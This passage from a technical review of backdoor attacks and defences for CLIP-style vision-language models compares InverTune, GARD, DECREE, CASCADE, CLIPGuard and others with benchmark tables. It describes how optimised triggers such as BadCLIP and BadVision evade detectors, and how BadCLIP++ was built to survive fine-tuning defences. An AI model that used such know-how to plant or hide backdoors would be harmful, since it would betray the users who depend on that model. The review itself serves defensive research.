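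The reconstructed trigger consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where and how strongly the pattern replaces the image:

$$\tilde x=m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$$

InverTune adjusts both to minimise

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_2\lVert f(\tilde x)-f(x)\rVert+\lambda_3\bigl(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde x,x)\bigr)+\lambda_4\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The alignment term requires the triggered image to match the target's caption better than any other class caption. The next term limits how far the image's embedding moves. The SSIM term, which measures how similar two pictures look, limits visible changes, and the last term keeps the mask small. Without these limits, the search could paste a picture of a mushroom over the photograph, which would reveal nothing about the backdoor. Against BadCLIP, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and succeeded 89.72%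 of the time, compared with 98.36% for the real trigger.

For the repair, InverTune runs clean images through the network with and without the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers whose average activations change unusually strongly, then splits the neurons in them into two groups by the size of the change. Only the more affected group receives updates, which minimise

$$\sum_{i\in\text{critical}}\lVert a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert s_{\text{new}}(x)-s_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

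where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i and s denotes the similarities between clean images and captions. The first term makes the neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the clean one, and the second keeps normal behaviour in place. When Sun and colleagues set β to 0, the attack success rate fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give. They used β = 0.5.

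This repair takes only 200 training steps and 64 clean images, although the method as a whole uses 50,000 images from ImageNet. The selected neurons were all in the last of four stages on ResNet-50, and in the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks on ViT-B/32. He and colleagues traced patches mainly to the last layer, but they measured what each component adds to the final representation, while InverTune measures how much activations change relative to their usual size. The network may respond to a trigger in its middle layers and turn that response into a change of class at the end, which would be consistent with both results.

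In Sun and colleagues' experiments, InverTune reduced BadCLIP's attack success rate to 0.49% on ResNet-50 and 0.17% on ViT-B/32. Clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25% on ResNet-50 and from 60.97% to 54.83% on ViT-B/32. When they replaced the reconstructed trigger on ResNet-50 with the universal perturbation from the target search, the attack success rate was 54.33%. With adversarial examples aimed at the target class, "mushroom", it was 33.42%. Knowing the target helped, but reconstructing the trigger helped far more. ABD's 35.96% falls between the results for the two substitutes.

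InverTune can also handle several backdoors, though it may need more than one round. With four BadCLIP triggers, each for a different target, one round left three of them working between 20% and 24% of the time. A second round reduced the success rates of all four to 2.34% or less.

### When InverTune picks the wrong target

The later stages of InverTune depend heavily on the target label it identifies. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave it wrong labels for the "mushroom" backdoor. With "agaric" the attack success rate still fell to 0.97%, but with "maillot" it was 49.38% and with "bee" 78.88%. A similar label like "agaric" still works, apparently because its captions are close to those for "mushroom" in embedding space.

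Sun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a correct choice. They assume that the trigger shifts every image's embedding by roughly the same vector, which points towards the target's caption:

$$f(x+\text{trigger})\approx f(x)+v$$

Moving image embeddings along v is then the easiest way to make images match a wrong caption, so the search for a universal perturbation should find one with the same effect as the trigger. This holds only if the search can produce a change that moves embeddings along v. InverTune searches for a patch, and a patch may be unable to activate a backdoor that responds to a faint pattern across the whole image.

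Wang and colleagues tested InverTune on the BadCLIP model with a whole-image trigger, for which it had identified the target as "screen" instead of "banana". The attack succeeded 93.77% of the time before cleaning and 72.62% afterwards. When they gave InverTune the correct target and changed nothing else, the success rate after cleaning was 3.45%. Clean accuracy was 54.59% with either target. InverTune's reconstruction and repair steps can therefore deal with a whole-image trigger, and the defence failed because it chose the wrong target.

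The signal here was strong even though the choice was bad, so a defender could not have spotted the mistake from its strength. The search patch made the model predict "screen" for 72.95% of images, close to the 76.34% it classified as "banana" when the backdoor used the original patch. The signal was weaker with BadVision. The attack targeted "mushroom", but InverTune picked "maraca", whose share rose from 0.126% to 8.68%. The share for "mushroom" rose only from 0.296% to 1.012%.

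Whole-image triggers do not always cause this failure. In Sun and colleagues' tests, InverTune correctly identified the target for the Blended overlay, the SIG wave and the WaNet warp. All three are hand-made, and the first two change pixels much more strongly than BadVision does, which may make it easier for a patch to set off the same response. InverTune could be extended to search for whole-image perturbations as well as patches, and to try every target that either search suggests. This would probably help against BadVision, because BadVision's target was the class that gained most when Wang and colleagues optimised a whole-image change for each picture.

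### Finding perturbations without a target

Wang and colleagues' defence, GARD, uses both kinds of perturbation. It alternates between perturbing clean images and training the encoder to undo the perturbations, without trying to identify the target or reconstruct the trigger.

For each clean image x, GARD looks for a faint whole-image change δ and a patch q that move the embedding as far as possible:

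$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\bigl[1-\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x))\bigr],\qquad q^*=\arg\max_{q}\bigl[1-\cos(f(x\oplus q),f(x))\bigr]$$

The symbol ⊕ means pasting the patch, which is 32 by 32 pixels, onto the centre of the image. The whole-image change can alter each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Each search takes only six steps because GARD has to repeat it throughout training.

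The encoder then trains to give each disturbed image the embedding of the clean one. With x′ standing for either disturbed version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{x'}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[1-\cos\bigl(f(x'_n),\mathrm{sg}[f(x_n)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The marker sg means "stop gradient". Training treats the clean embedding as a fixed point, so the disturbed image has to move back to it. Without this, the encoder could also lower the loss by moving the clean image towards the disturbed one. GARD adds both losses, each with a weight of 0.8, to CLIP's contrastive loss on clean pairs:

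$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$$

GARD takes almost the opposite approach to PAR, which tries to move away from the poisoned model's embeddings, including those of clean images. GARD treats the clean-image embeddings as a reliable reference, since an attacker has to preserve normal behaviour to avoid suspicion. A backdoor is distinctive because a small change to the image causes a large change in the embedding. If an encoder keeps its embedding steady under any patch or faint pattern, such a trigger can't cause that large change, whichever class the attacker chose.

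ABD trains the model on one adversarial perturbation, computed in advance for all images, while GARD computes new ones for each image as the encoder changes. Once training has made the encoder resistant to one way of disturbing the embedding, GARD can find another.

Cleaning moved the embeddings of triggered images closer to those of their clean originals, as intended. On ViT-B/32, the average cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.309 to 0.993 for BadCLIP, so after cleaning the patch had almost no effect on the embedding. For BadVision the similarity rose from 0.548 to 0.817, which is enough to prevent the wrong classification in nearly all cases, although the trigger still noticeably changes the embedding.

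### Six attacks on two encoders

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison between GARD and the other defences themselves. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 models and six attacks, including BadEncoder, an older attack that alters only the image encoder and here uses a white patch as its trigger. The tables give attack success rates in percent, first for ViT-B/32:

| Attack | No defence | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
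|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.92 | 44.09 | 31.46 | 41.16 | 6.10 | 0.10 |
| Blended | 99.86 | 75.71 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| SIG | 99.55 | 22.81 | 7.96 | 43.16 | 9.91 | 0.88 |
| BadEncoder | 99.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| BadCLIP | 99.94 | 89.61 | 77.48 | 19.59 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| BadVision | 99.56 | 38.14 | 18.35 | 11.81 | 55.70 | 0.63 |

and then for ResNet-50:

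| Attack | No defence | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.47 | 35.55 | 21.95 | 0.97 | 5.61 | 0.11 |
| Blended | 99.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| SIG | 98.22 | 5.67 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 4.86 | 0.45 |
| BadEncoder | 98.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP | 99.38 | 89.68 | 19.97 | 2.50 | 6.06 | 0.03 |
| BadVision | 84.71 | 11.49 | 28.74 | 2.10 | 33.45 | 0.05 |

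GARD is the only defence that kept the attack success rate below 1% throughout. BadCLIP was the hardest attack for CleanCLIP on ViT-B/32, while BadVision was by far the hardest for InverTune on both encoders. A defence's result against one optimised trigger is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against the other.

Optimised triggers were not always the hardest to remove. On ViT-B/32, the hand-made BadNets patch survived CleanCLIP and PAR better than BadVision did. The patch in these experiments was plain yellow instead of random noise, and this simple change probably made the backdoor much harder to remove, as the stripes did. PAR left the yellow patch with an attack success rate of 41.16%, whereas in Singh and colleagues' tests it had reduced a noise patch's rate to 0.1% on the same type of encoder.

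PAR came close to GARD on ResNet-50, where it cut every attack's success rate to 2.5% or less, and it did better than GARD against SIG. However, its zero-shot accuracy on the BadCLIP model was lower, at 50.46% compared with GARD's 54.88%. Its results on ViT-B/32 were much weaker. PAR's settings may be partly responsible, because Wang and colleagues took its starting learning rate from the InverTune experiments, and it was a tenth of the rate Singh and colleagues had used. In the InverTune experiments, PAR left BadCLIP with a success rate of 76.37% on ViT-B/32, nearly four times the rate in the table above.

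The defences also used different clean data. CleanCLIP and PAR used 500,000 captioned images from CC3M, InverTune used 50,000 images from ImageNet, and GARD used 20,000. GARD still did best when Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 images. Its clean accuracy is harder to interpret, because GARD trains on labelled ImageNet photographs with captions like "a photo of a dog" and is also tested on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the BadCLIP model on those photographs with the contrastive loss alone raised its accuracy from 60.58% to 62.66%, so GARD's 61.01% on that model does not show that the defence avoids any loss of accuracy.

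None of the six attacks uses the striped patch, the triangles or the "Watermarked" text, the triggers against which CleanCLIP and PAR were least effective. GARD's patch search should help against the striped patch. The result for the text is harder to predict, because the text extends beyond a small square and changes pixels by far more than 8 brightness levels, GARD's limit for whole-image changes. But GARD did remove Blended and SIG, which also exceed that limit, so its perturbations evidently don't have to include the actual trigger.

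### Why both shapes of perturbation matter

Wang and colleagues removed GARD's two added losses in turn and measured each backdoor's remaining attack success rate, in percent, on ViT-B/32.

| Version of GARD | BadCLIP (patch) | BadVision (whole image) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 99.90 | 73.87 |
| With patches only | 0.31 | 36.63 |
| With whole-image changes only | 99.84 | 0.97 |
| With both | 0.82 | 0.63 |

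Training against one kind of perturbation fully removed only triggers of that kind. Training against whole-image changes had no effect on BadCLIP's patch. Training against patches halved the success rate of BadVision's whole-image trigger, but more than a third of the attacks still worked. The same limitation caused errors in InverTune's target search.

GARD's changes to the image do not have to match the trigger's shape exactly. A 16-by-16 patch, the same size as BadCLIP's trigger, left an attack success rate of 6.64%, while a 48-by-48 patch left 0.06%, probably because a larger patch gives the search more ways to disturb the embedding. For whole-image changes, the limit on how much each pixel could change hardly mattered, and even 2 brightness levels were enough to reduce BadVision's success rate to 0.65%.

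Ordinary adversarial training has the same weakness as the version with only whole-image changes. Wang and colleagues adapted the standard method to CLIP. Their version finds a faint whole-image change that raises the contrastive loss, then trains the model to match the altered image with its caption, while also training it on clean pairs. They used the same 20,000 images and the same number of training passes as for GARD. On ResNet-50, this cut the success rates of the overlay and wave triggers to 0.01% and 0.20%, but the BadNets patch still worked 54.03% of the time and BadCLIP 76.58%. Clean accuracy was also lower than with GARD for every attack on both encoders. Making a model robust to small perturbations may therefore not remove a backdoor, because the trigger may lie outside the set of perturbations used in training.

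Whole-image triggers also seem to require more clean data to remove. With 1,000 images, GARD reduced BadCLIP to 14.62% but left BadVision at 87.59%. With 10,000, it reduced them to 2.10% and 15.91%. BadVision fell below 1% only with the full 20,000 images.

GARD's results also give weak support to the claim that clean photographs of the target protect an optimised backdoor by reinforcing it. Wang and colleagues repeated the BadCLIP experiment without the 20 photographs of the target class. GARD was effective in both experiments, with an attack success rate of 0.82% when the photographs were included and 0.03% when they were not. The difference fits the claim, but it is less than one percentage point and comes from a single pair of experiments.

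### Changing prompts or weight directions

Other methods leave most of the model unchanged. Class-wise prompt tuning (2025) constructs a stand-in trigger, then adjusts the text prompt for each class so that images carrying the trigger are no longer classified as the target. This protects a classifier that uses the new prompts, but it does not repair the image encoder, so anyone who uses that encoder with other captions, or without captions, would still be exposed. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* instead places the learned prompts in the image encoder and trains them to repel features not needed to recognise the classes in the clean data.

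*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents OrthoPurify, which directly edits the weights of models that answer questions about pictures. In its main setting, the attacker alters only the adapter, a small network that passes the image encoder's output to a language model. The defender needs the adapter's original weights, which are usually public, and a few clean examples.

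OrthoPurify subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones to get the update ΔW, and finds the main directions in which the weights changed. It then fine-tunes the original adapter on the clean examples for a few steps, which shows roughly which directions an honest update would take. Across six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, most of the main directions in the two updates were within 30 degrees of each other, while one in the backdoored update was more than 70 degrees away from the honest ones. OrthoPurify treats directions more than 50 degrees away as hijacked and removes them in a single step:

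$$W_{\text{clean}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

The columns of D are the hijacked directions, so the subtraction removes the part of the update along them and keeps the rest. This reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL without retraining the backdoored model. The six attacks tested did not include BadCLIP or BadVision. Optimised triggers could be harder to remove, because a trigger that already lies near its target may need a smaller change to the weights, which may not stand out as a separate direction.

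## Can optimised backdoors be detected instead of removed?

Removing a backdoor means changing the model, which usually reduces its accuracy. Defenders can instead scan a downloaded model, check the image-caption pairs used for training, or check each image a running model receives, and reject anything suspicious. DECREE, a widely used scan for image encoders, failed to detect BadCLIP's optimised patch. Checks on training pairs have worked better against BadCLIP, but catching every poisoned pair also means discarding many clean ones.

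### Counting false alarms

Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything beyond a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items they flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items they flag. A looser threshold raises both.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate at full detection is a stricter measure. It is the share of clean items a detector flags when its threshold is loose enough to catch every poisoned item. Researchers can calculate this rate because they know which items they poisoned, but a real defender has to choose a threshold without that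 information.

A detector that doesn't change the model's weights leaves its clean accuracy unchanged, but it adds false alarms and extra computation. If a service checks 100,000 images a day and 100 of them carry a trigger, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images. Even if it catches all 100 triggered images, only about one alarm in 51 is genuine. If rejected images counted as errors and rejections were spread evenly across correctly and incorrectly classified images, a model with 60% clean accuracy would in effect have 57%.

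### Scanning a finished model

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, a detection method that needs neither class labels nor a guess at the target. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder produces similar embeddings for unrelated images when they carry the trigger. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between random images from 0.244 to 0.990. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.219 to 0.292.

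DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that produces this collapse. If t is the pattern and a is the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, the search solves

$$\min_{a,t}\ \lVert a\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\bigl(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\bigr)\ge 0.99,\qquad x'=(1-a)\odot x+a\odot t$$

over a batch of N images. Any encoder will give similar embeddings if the pattern covers enough of every picture, but a backdoored encoder should need much less coverage. DECREE divides the size of a by its largest possible value and treats a result below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. In tests on 444 encoders, it missed 3 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes a newer attack, still uses DECREE with the same threshold.

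Liang and colleagues ran DECREE on BadCLIP and several other attacks:

| Encoder | DECREE's size measure |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.167 |
| BadCLIP | 0.136 |
| BadEncoder | 0.054 |
| Carlini and Terzis's patch | 0.054 |
| Blended | 0.048 |
| TrojVQA | 0.017 |

BadCLIP was the only attack above the threshold. Its patch covers about 0.5% of the image, but DECREE found a pattern that amounted to 13.6% and was spread across the whole image, so it did not recover the patch. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the small weight changes that an optimised trigger needs. But TrojVQA also uses an optimised patch and was the easiest to detect.

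The variety of BadCLIP's captions may matter more. All three backdoors that DECREE missed in its original tests were in CLIP models with caption targets. Feng and colleagues suggest that triggered images cluster less tightly when the target is several captions rather than a single picture. TrojVQA fits its patch to one sentence, whereas BadCLIP uses many natural captions, so BadCLIP's triggered images may never reach an average similarity of 0.99.

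A threshold of 0.15 would have flagged BadCLIP but not the clean encoder in this table. It would probably produce more false alarms elsewhere, though, since two clean encoders already scored below 0.1. It would also have missed BadVision, whose faint whole-image trigger scored 0.220. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole image.

DECREE also examines only the image encoder. An attacker who supplies learned captions for a classifier can plant a backdoor without changing either of CLIP's encoders, so *CLIP-Inspector* scans the finished classifier. It uses images unrelated to the classifier's task to reconstruct a perturbation for each class, then reports whether there is a backdoor and which class is the target.

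Scans of the text encoder have also improved. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, a detector for triggers made of words. In a backdoored text encoder, the trigger word draws most of the attention from the other words, and the vectors for all the words in the sentence become similar. AMDET searches for an artificial word vector that has this effect and also changes the meaning of the sentence. It also compares the suspect encoder's output with that of an official version assumed to be clean.

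The search also succeeded on OpenAI's official CLIP model, which nobody had deliberately backdoored. To tell such "natural backdoors" from planted ones, AMDET checks how the search loss changes around the vector it found. The loss tends to form a smooth, symmetrical basin around planted backdoors and a more irregular surface around natural ones.

On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, AMDET found 88.89% of the backdoors on average, and 91.87% of its alarms were correct. A scan took about five and a half minutes. For CLIP models with a text trigger and a text target, the results imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean models. At that rate, most alarms would be false if only one downloaded model in a hundred were backdoored. AMDET also doesn't solve the problem BadCLIP poses for DECREE, because BadCLIP's trigger is in the image.

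### Finding poisoned training pairs

The filters in RoCLIP's and SafeCLIP's experiments looked for captions that don't match their images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked instead at how isolated each image's embedding is. They train a CLIP model on the untrusted data, embed a random batch of 2,048 pairs and find each image's 16 nearest neighbours. One of their scores is

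$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the k nearest neighbours of image q, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A score near 1 means that the image's surroundings are as crowded as its neighbours' surroundings. If the 16th neighbour is 0.9 away from the image but typically 0.6 away from those neighbours, the score is 1.5, which suggests an outlier. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on the local dimension of the data.

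Triggered images cluster tightly together, but searching for isolated images can still detect them when few are poisoned. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains only about two triggered images, so most of their 16 nearest neighbours must be clean images, which lie far away. With 10% poisoned, DAO's AUROC fell to 0.649, but it recovered to 0.9998 when Huang and colleagues compared each image with 256 neighbours.

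On ResNet-50, DAO had an AUROC of 0.9986 both for a hand-made patch and for BLTO, a trigger produced by optimisation. It did worse on ViT-B/16, where, despite a high AUROC of 0.9527 for the patch, catching 95% of the poisoned images meant flagging 30.33% of the clean ones. The plain distance to the 16th neighbour did better, with a false-positive rate of 6.23%.

False alarms do less harm when filtering training data than in a running service, because a model can learn from the pairs that remain. Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model from scratch. The patch's attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Some of the discarded pairs were useless, such as those with placeholder pictures for images that were no longer available. The scoring took 15 minutes on four A100 processors, but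 it requires a trained model, and each training run took about 100 processor-hours.

Huang and colleagues' scores also flagged an apparent backdoor that nobody had planted. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. When a trigger reconstructed from their own model was added to ImageNet photographs, the model matched 92.38% of them to that caption. The same procedure on a public OpenCLIP model gave 98.92%. A trigger built the same way for "great white shark" succeeded 45.37% of the time in one run and 13.09% in another. A detector may therefore find a real weakness even if there was no attacker.

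### CASCADE and BadCLIP's poisoned pairs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, tested several detectors on BadCLIP, including DAO and their own method, CASCADE. CASCADE first uses a captioning model to turn each image's embedding into the embedding of a suitable caption, $\hat t$. It then calculates

$$\Delta=\bigl|\cos(f(x),\hat t)-\cos(f(x),g(t))\bigr|$$

where g(t) is the embedding of the caption that came with the image. The difference should be small if that caption describes the picture and large if it doesn't. CASCADE fits three bell curves to these differences and accepts a pair as clean if it has more than an 80% probability of belonging to the lowest curve. The 100 pairs with the largest differences become a reference set of presumed poisoned pairs. All others remain undecided.

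To settle the undecided pairs, CASCADE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges a new item by its rank among known examples. Captions that name the same target tend to have similar embeddings. CASCADE therefore calculates α, which is 1 minus a caption's average similarity to the captions in the reference set, and does the same for each reference caption against the others. The result is a p-value:

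$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{q+1}$$

Here q, the size of the reference set, is 100. If 40 reference captions are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 41/101, or about 0.41, and CASCADE flags the pair because its caption fits in with the poisoned ones. If the new caption is further from the set than all 100, p is about 0.01, which is below the cut-off of 0.05, so CASCADE accepts the pair.

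Under the method's assumptions, a cut-off of 0.05 lets through at most 5% of the poisoned pairs that reach this stage. This limit doesn't apply to false alarms or to poisoned pairs that the first stage has already accepted. It also depends on the reference set resembling a random sample of poisoned pairs, which Chen and colleagues call an idealised condition. CASCADE deliberately picks the worst-matched pairs for this set, and in their BadCLIP experiment 96.5% of the set was poisoned.

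The table shows their results for BadCLIP with 0.5% of the training pairs poisoned. The last two columns give the outcome, in percent, of training on the pairs each method kept. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between an image and its caption.

| Method | AUROC | False-positive rate at full detection (%) | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 58.60 | 98.85 |
| CLIPScore | 0.9010 | 64.77 | – | – |
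| SafeCLIP's filter | 0.7186 | 66.53 | – | – |
| DAO | 0.9424 | 8.68 | 54.61 | 11.62 |
| CASCADE | 0.9358 | 15.44 | 57.41 | 0.26 |

When set to catch every poisoned pair, CLIPScore flagged more clean pairs for BadCLIP than for any of the other eight attacks. This is expected, because BadCLIP's patch makes an image match its false caption. BadCLIP also defeated CASCADE's first stage. When Chen and colleagues trained only on the pairs that stage accepted, the attack still succeeded 89.27% of the time. The second stage worked because it compares captions with one another, and BadCLIP's captions all have to name the target.

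DAO's result suggests that BadCLIP's triggered images remain fairly isolated, which fits the separate cluster Sun and colleagues saw in their plots. If optimisation had placed these images among real photographs of the target, they would have had close neighbours, at least in batches containing such photographs.

In a million pairs with 5,000 poisoned, detecting every BadCLIP pair would mean discarding about 86,000 clean pairs with DAO and 154,000 with CASCADE. Yet the model trained on the pairs CASCADE kept had higher clean accuracy and a much lower attack success rate. The thresholds may explain this, because training used the pairs kept at each method's chosen threshold, not at the threshold needed to detect every poisoned pair. CASCADE's AUROC for BadCLIP also varied, reaching 0.9932 with 2% of the pairs poisoned and 0.993 with "volcano" as the target.

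CASCADE's lead over DAO on hand-made triggers is less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues report experiments on ResNet-50, but their DAO scores for the BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG triggers are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for ViT-B/16. For Blended, Chen and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.8450 for DAO, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 0.9988 on ResNet-50.

CASCADE added only 12 minutes to training, but it can't check images once a model is in use because it needs a caption for each image and a collection of poisoned pairs for comparison.

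### Checking images when the model is in use

*BDetCLIP* (2024) uses contrastive prompting, which tests each incoming image by changing the text that CLIP compares it with. For each class, a language model writes descriptions that fit the class and random texts that disrupt its meaning. A clean photograph of a dog should match a fitting description much better than a disrupted one. In a triggered photograph, the trigger dominates the embedding, so the choice of text should make less difference. BDetCLIP flags images for which the difference in similarity is unusually small.

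This detection method requires no retraining and no access to the model's weights. Optimised triggers could be harder for it to detect than hand-made ones. Because BadCLIP optimises its trigger against a range of captions, a triggered image's similarity scores with accurate and inaccurate descriptions of bananas might be close to those of a real banana photograph.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy look for the trigger in the image itself. Their defence, CLIPGuard, divides the picture into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves:

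$$\Delta_i=\lVert f(x^{(i)})-f(x)\rVert_2$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the image with cell i masked. Covering a patch of grass should change the embedding very little, while covering a trigger should change it a lot. A segmentation model then outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells, and CLIPGuard replaces each of them with plausible background. If this moves the embedding far enough and lowers the image's similarity to the captions it had matched best, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repair.

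Against BadCLIP on ViT-B/16, CLIPGuard cut the attack success rate from 98.23% to 3.34% on STL-10 and from 98.80% to 2.13% on ImageNet images. Clean accuracy fell from 88.60% to 81.67% on STL-10 and from 58.60% to 55.34% on ImageNet. CLIPGuard does not change the model, so these losses must come from repairs to clean images. Painting over the region that most affects a clean image's embedding can remove the object CLIP needs to classify it.

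The ImageNet result needs particular caution. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say they tested on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, so a clean accuracy of 58.60% would be surprisingly low. That figure and the attack success rate without a defence almost exactly match the results Liang and colleagues published for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a different encoder, ResNet-50.

CLIPGuard should work better against BadCLIP's small patch than against a whole-image trigger like BadVision's, because masking one grid cell leaves most of a whole-image pattern in place. It did reduce the Blended overlay's attack success rate to 6.19% on STL-10, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test BadVision. At the grid size they recommend, CLIPGuard took 0.95 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card. At that speed, checking the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take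 about 13 hours.

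## Do defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the attacks in these experiments are older than the defences. An attacker who publishes a model today can first read about PAR, InverTune and GARD, then keep changing the backdoor until it survives them. Researchers call an attack designed with this knowledge adaptive. All three defences withstood their developers' own adaptive attacks, but those attacks were few and some were weak. BadCLIP++, a February 2026 successor to BadCLIP, survived four fine-tuning defences almost intact, but those four did not include PAR, InverTune or GARD.

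### What an adaptive test has to show

A defence that works well against one attack can fail against the next. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, Liang and colleagues found that CleanerCLIP cut the original BadCLIP's attack success rate to 1.61% but left BadCLIP++'s at 96.32%. With UBT, which makes a model unlearn suspicious training pairs, the two rates were 0.02% and 98.67%. PSBD, a filter for training data, caught 92.8% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs but only 0.3% of BadCLIP++'s, while flagging about half of the clean pairs in both cases. BadCLIP++ targets fine-tuning and detection in general rather than one particular defence, so it isn't even adaptive in the strict sense.

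The attacker can also test their model against a published defence as often as they like before releasing the model, whereas the defender has to choose a method and its settings without knowing the trigger.

An adaptive test should therefore give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and attack whatever the defence relies on, which for InverTune is identifying the right target. The attack has to work before cleaning, or its failure afterwards doesn't show that the defence stopped it. It should also survive cleaning at least as well as the ordinary attack, since a real attacker could always use that one instead. A successful attack reveals a weakness in the defence, but even in a well-designed test, a failed attack doesn't show that the defence would stop other attacks.

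### BadCLIP++ and the defences it faced

Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP++ to make poisoned pairs look less mismatched and to help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning. Its trigger is a small patch that looks like a QR code. They planted the backdoor in OpenAI's ResNet-50 model with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, then applied four fine-tuning defences. One of these, TSC, exploits symmetries in a network's weights. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and its last row gives the clean accuracy of the BadCLIP++ model.

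| Attack | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 64.52 | 17.13 | 38.77 | 93.89 |
| TrojVQA | 84.50 | 44.30 | 9.16 | 95.25 |
| BadCLIP | 92.50 | 89.60 | 1.61 | 96.57 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.98 | 96.32 | 99.99 |
| *CA with BadCLIP++* | 54.12 | 54.45 | 53.22 | 55.51 |

The CleanerCLIP result is the most informative, because that defence had nearly eliminated BadCLIP. Surviving TSC is weak evidence, since even the BadNets patch survived it. The CleanCLIP comparison is less reliable than it looks, because its BadCLIP figures match those from the original 2023 experiments, and Singh and colleagues later removed much more of BadCLIP with better settings. Some of the older figures also seem to have been shifted by one column. The rates listed for the SIG wave after contrastive fine-tuning and CleanCLIP are the 2023 rates for no defence and contrastive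 fine-tuning, respectively.

The full evaluation of BadCLIP++ covered 19 defences, including detectors and methods that act during training. It left out PAR, which had been public since 2024, and all methods that retrain the encoder on adversarial images, such as InverTune and GARD. The published tests of InverTune and GARD don't include BadCLIP++ either. GARD might remove this backdoor, because the trigger is again a 16-by-16 patch, but that is a guess.

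The abstract of *BadCLIP++* reports an attack success rate above 99.90% under all 19 defences, but the paper's own results show that SafeCLIP reduced it to 0.37%. Liang and colleagues dismiss SafeCLIP as impractical because clean accuracy was only 15.21%. But clean accuracy with SafeCLIP was just 20.94% in their experiment without an attack, so most of the loss probably comes from training a model from scratch on a small dataset.

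BadCLIP++ is also weaker when the attacker can only contribute data. Without the parts that require control of training, it succeeded 98.92% of the time before cleaning and 81.13% after CleanCLIP, compared with 89.60% after CleanCLIP for the original BadCLIP. This is probably because its captions are less conspicuous. When Liang and colleagues gave BadCLIP the same kind of captions, its success rate fell to 63.22% before cleaning and 23.95% after CleanCLIP. An attacker who wants poisoned pairs to pass inspection therefore gets a backdoor that survives cleaning less well, unless they also control training.

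### How far the persistence proof reaches

Liang and colleagues also refine the original BadCLIP argument about why the backdoor should last. They bound the change in the loss on triggered images, L_p, after one clean fine-tuning step, and include the curvature that the earlier estimate left out:

$$\Delta L_p\ \le\ -\eta\,\langle\nabla L_p,\nabla L_c\rangle+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2$$

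As before, L_c is the loss on clean pairs and η is the step size; κ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss surface. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the step is small enough, cleaning strengthens the backdoor or leaves it unchanged.

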